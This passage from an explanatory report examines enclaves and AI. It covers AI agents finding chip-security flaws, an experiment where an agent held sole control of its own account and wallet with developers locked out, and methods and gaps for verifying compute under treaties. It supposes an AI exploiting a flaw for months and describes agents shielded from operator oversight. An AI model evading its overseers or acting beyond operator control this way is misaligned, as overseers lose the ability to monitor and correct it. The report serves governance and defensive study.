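MacDonald and colleagues also tested the agents on 34 bugs in Caliptra that the maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash found 10, while those running on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon found 17, including all five serious enough to have CVE numbers.

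A confirmed bug does not necessarily let an attacker into an enclave. Some of the 64 bugs consist of a missing safeguard that would matter only in combination with another attack. The agents demonstrated their findings in simulators and test programs, not on the chips. In Google's review, people wrote the working demonstrations. Neither study shows an AI system breaking into a running enclave by itself, but both show that finding the flaws now takes few resources.

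Defenders can use the same tools. Three root-of-trust projects now use Mjolnir to examine proposed code changes, and it scanned more than 800 in four months. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* announces that Intel will scan its drivers and firmware with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Scanning before release is especially valuable for hardware, because nobody can patch a flaw in a chip's circuits or permanent start-up code after manufacture.

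Flaws in products already in use take much longer to repair than to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by May 22, 2026, and that the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Many of the disclosures were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

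Fixes to processor firmware take longer still. Google's team examined TDX in the second and third quarters of 2025, and Intel delivered the fixes between September and December. Intel planned to publish the flaws in February 2026 before starting the process that lets verifiers tell whether a machine has the fixes. An AI system that had found the worst flaw at the same time as Google could have had months to use it. A careful user could still have avoided that flaw by refusing any virtual machine whose attestation report showed that the operator could move it. Rejecting optional features that the agent does not need is a good general rule for verifiers, since each one adds code that may contain flaws. Support for moving virtual machines and for running one inside another added almost 35,000 lines of code to Intel's module.

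### An agent that holds its own keys

When an AI system runs inside an enclave, the protection works in its favour and shields it from the operator, whatever it is doing.

In 2024, a team from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots used this to give an agent sole control of a Twitter account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains that they wanted to prove that no human was secretly running the account. A developer who has seen the password can always post in the agent's name, and a promise to forget it proves nothing. The handover worked as follows:

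1. The developers started a program in an Intel TDX virtual machine and gave it the passwords to an email account and a Twitter account.
2. The program checked that nobody could recover the email account by other means. It then replaced both passwords with new ones that it generated inside the enclave.
3. It linked the Twitter account to that email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, so the developers had no way back in.
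4. It obtained an attestation report that contained the account's name. The published code requested this report only after changing the password, so the report was evidence that the program had sole control.

The wallet was simpler, because whoever has its private key controls the money. The program generated that key inside the enclave and never sent it out. From then on, the agent posted every 30 minutes. The virtual machine had no administrator login, and the developers could do nothing to the agent except stop it.

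The experiment did not prove that nobody else controlled the agent. The language model ran outside the enclave, on services the program reached through a company called OpenRouter. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the requests faithfully. Anyone who controlled the model could have decided what the agent posted, even without its password. Twitter could also have suspended the account. Since TEE.fail, the same demonstration would also need evidence of who had custody of the machine.

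### Limits have to be in the code

Nous Research and Flashbots gave up the account for only seven days. After that, the program printed the passwords to a log that the developers could read, so they could take the account back or pass it to another agent.

The handover happened because the developers had written it into the program before launch, and the hardware did nothing to ensure it. If they had left it out, the program would have had a different measurement but an equally valid attestation report, and the developers could not have recovered the passwords from the enclave. An enclave limits who can see inside it, but not what the program posts, buys or sends over the network.

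Anyone who wants such limits must therefore make sure the measured code contains them. The code could cap the agent's spending, restrict where it sends data, keep a log for a named inspector, or hand over its passwords on a fixed date. One way to build this is Omega's separate layer for checking tool calls, because the agent cannot change its rules. Outsiders can then read the published code and confirm from the attestation report that the limits are present. An enclave can make an agent easier to trust in this respect, since the operator of an ordinary machine could secretly remove the limits.

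An operator that did not insist on limits beforehand has few options later. It can often read the program before launch, because the host software loads it into the enclave, but it cannot see what the program downloads or decides afterwards. On Patidar and colleagues' platform, the machine's owner sees even less, because the disk arrives encrypted.

The operator can still cut the power or the network connection. Nous Research notes that its agent ran on one machine and that anyone there could pull the plug. This stops the agent effectively, but it is a poor way to supervise it because the operator sees only encrypted traffic and its timing, and so may not know when to intervene. Stopping the email agent would also stop all its legitimate work. If several operators ran copies of an agent, all of them would have to act to stop it.

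### One attested machine among many

Outsiders may also distrust the company that develops the AI. Suppose an international agreement limits the training of new models, and a developer declares that its data centre of 10,000 GPUs runs only existing ones. According to a June 2026 post by Gloria Z on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, an inspector checking this has three questions: whether the declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, and whether the declarations cover everything the data centre did.

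Attestation can help an inspector check accuracy and compliance with the rules. The measured program could record each request and the computing power it used, and the inspector could confirm that this program was running. Attestation provides almost no evidence that the records are complete, because the developer can run a second, unmonitored virtual machine beside the attested one. The attested machine cannot detect this, since an enclave that could inspect its neighbours could also read their users' data.

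The inspector could demand a report from every GPU in the building. This would help, but a GPU that is running approved work when it reports may run something else an hour later. The inspector would also get no reports from GPUs it did not know about.

Even a small gap may be enough to break an agreement. Gloria Z's estimate for a developer that hides 1 percent of its capacity assumes that each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the institute's draft treaty is:

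*time = limit ÷ (hidden share × number of GPUs × speed of each)*

*= 10²⁴ ÷ (0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days*

She rounds this to about 100 days. The estimate also assumes that the hidden GPUs always work at full speed, which real training does not achieve. At 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 290 days. The formula also shows how quickly the problem grows with the size of the data centre:

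| Hidden share | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 1% | 116 days | 12 days |
| 5% | 23 days | 2.3 days |

To rule out a violation, the inspector would have to account for about 99.7 percent of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs running at full speed for a year, or about 99.97 percent for 100,000 GPUs.

### Accounting for the rest

The most direct way to close this gap is compute accounting, in which the inspector adds up the declared work it has verified and compares the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible, in less than a year. It also explains why the totals may not match. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference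 is five times the treaty's limit, even though the developer has hidden nothing. The inspector would need to understand each workload well enough to tell this kind of repetition from a secret training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using sensors outside the chips for this accounting. One option is to assume that the declared work ran efficiently. Another is to check that every physical signal matches some declared workload. Both need other methods to verify the declarations and protect the sensors from tampering.

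*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the matching approach on one NVIDIA H200. A probe clamped around the power supply recorded the current while the GPU did permitted work or was idle. A statistical model learned these patterns and flagged anything else, so the inspector didn't need to predict how a developer might disguise its training. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

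This is an impressive result for a first test, but the conditions were far from those of a data centre. The AI model had only 168 million parameters, and the test did not include a developer who adapted to the monitor. At the same false alarm rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that the method depends on a clean recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out something innocent, such as idle time, constant alarms reveal the mistake. But if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as permitted work, with no sign that anything is wrong.

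Earlier work trained detectors on labelled examples instead. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of model, and that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98 percent across nine types of GPU. Detection rates fell to between 43 and 88 percent against some disguises not seen in training, though Gargiulo and Kulp brought theirs back up to at least 98 percent by adding a second test.

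Recognising training also does not reveal how much computation took place, which is what the treaty limits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computation that a given power recording allows. The bound is deliberately cautious, and its value to an inspector will depend on whether it can be tight enough to exclude a fraction of 1 percent.

In recomputation, the inspector tests the declarations by picking some declared workloads at random and running them again, perhaps in an enclave to keep the model and the users' data private. If 1 percent of the declarations are false and each false one fails the check, the chance that *n* checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*. That is 63 percent after 100 checks and 95 percent after 300, so an inspector could catch false declarations without repeating much of the data centre's work. Recomputation cannot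 find work that the developer never declared, so inspectors would combine it with power measurements or compute accounting.

Gloria Z describes two more possibilities. Network meters could check for the traffic patterns of training, which differ from those of answering users. An inspector could send surprise challenges that a GPU can answer in time only if it holds the declared model in its memory. Counters inside the chip would give more detailed evidence, but researchers have shown that such counters can reveal an enclave's secrets.

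| Method | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Whether verified work adds up to total capacity | Proposed; no settled way to make the total tight enough |
| Power measurements | Whether a GPU is training, or how much it could be computing | Tests on single GPUs for the kind of work; a theoretical bound for the amount |
| Network meters and memory challenges | Whether traffic and loaded models match the declarations | Proposed as supporting evidence |
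| Recomputation in enclaves | Whether a declared workload really ran as described | Research tests with small models |

Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave a more hopeful estimate for compute accounting a year earlier. Her view seems closer to the evidence, since nobody has shown that these methods together can account for more than 99 percent of a large data centre.

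Measurements from outside the chip have an important advantage over attestation. A developer that owns the servers could forge attestation reports with a stolen key, but the key would not change the current a GPU draws. However, Kimpson's test assumes that the inspector controls the probe and the developer cannot touch it, so someone would have to guard thousands of sensors inside the developer's building.
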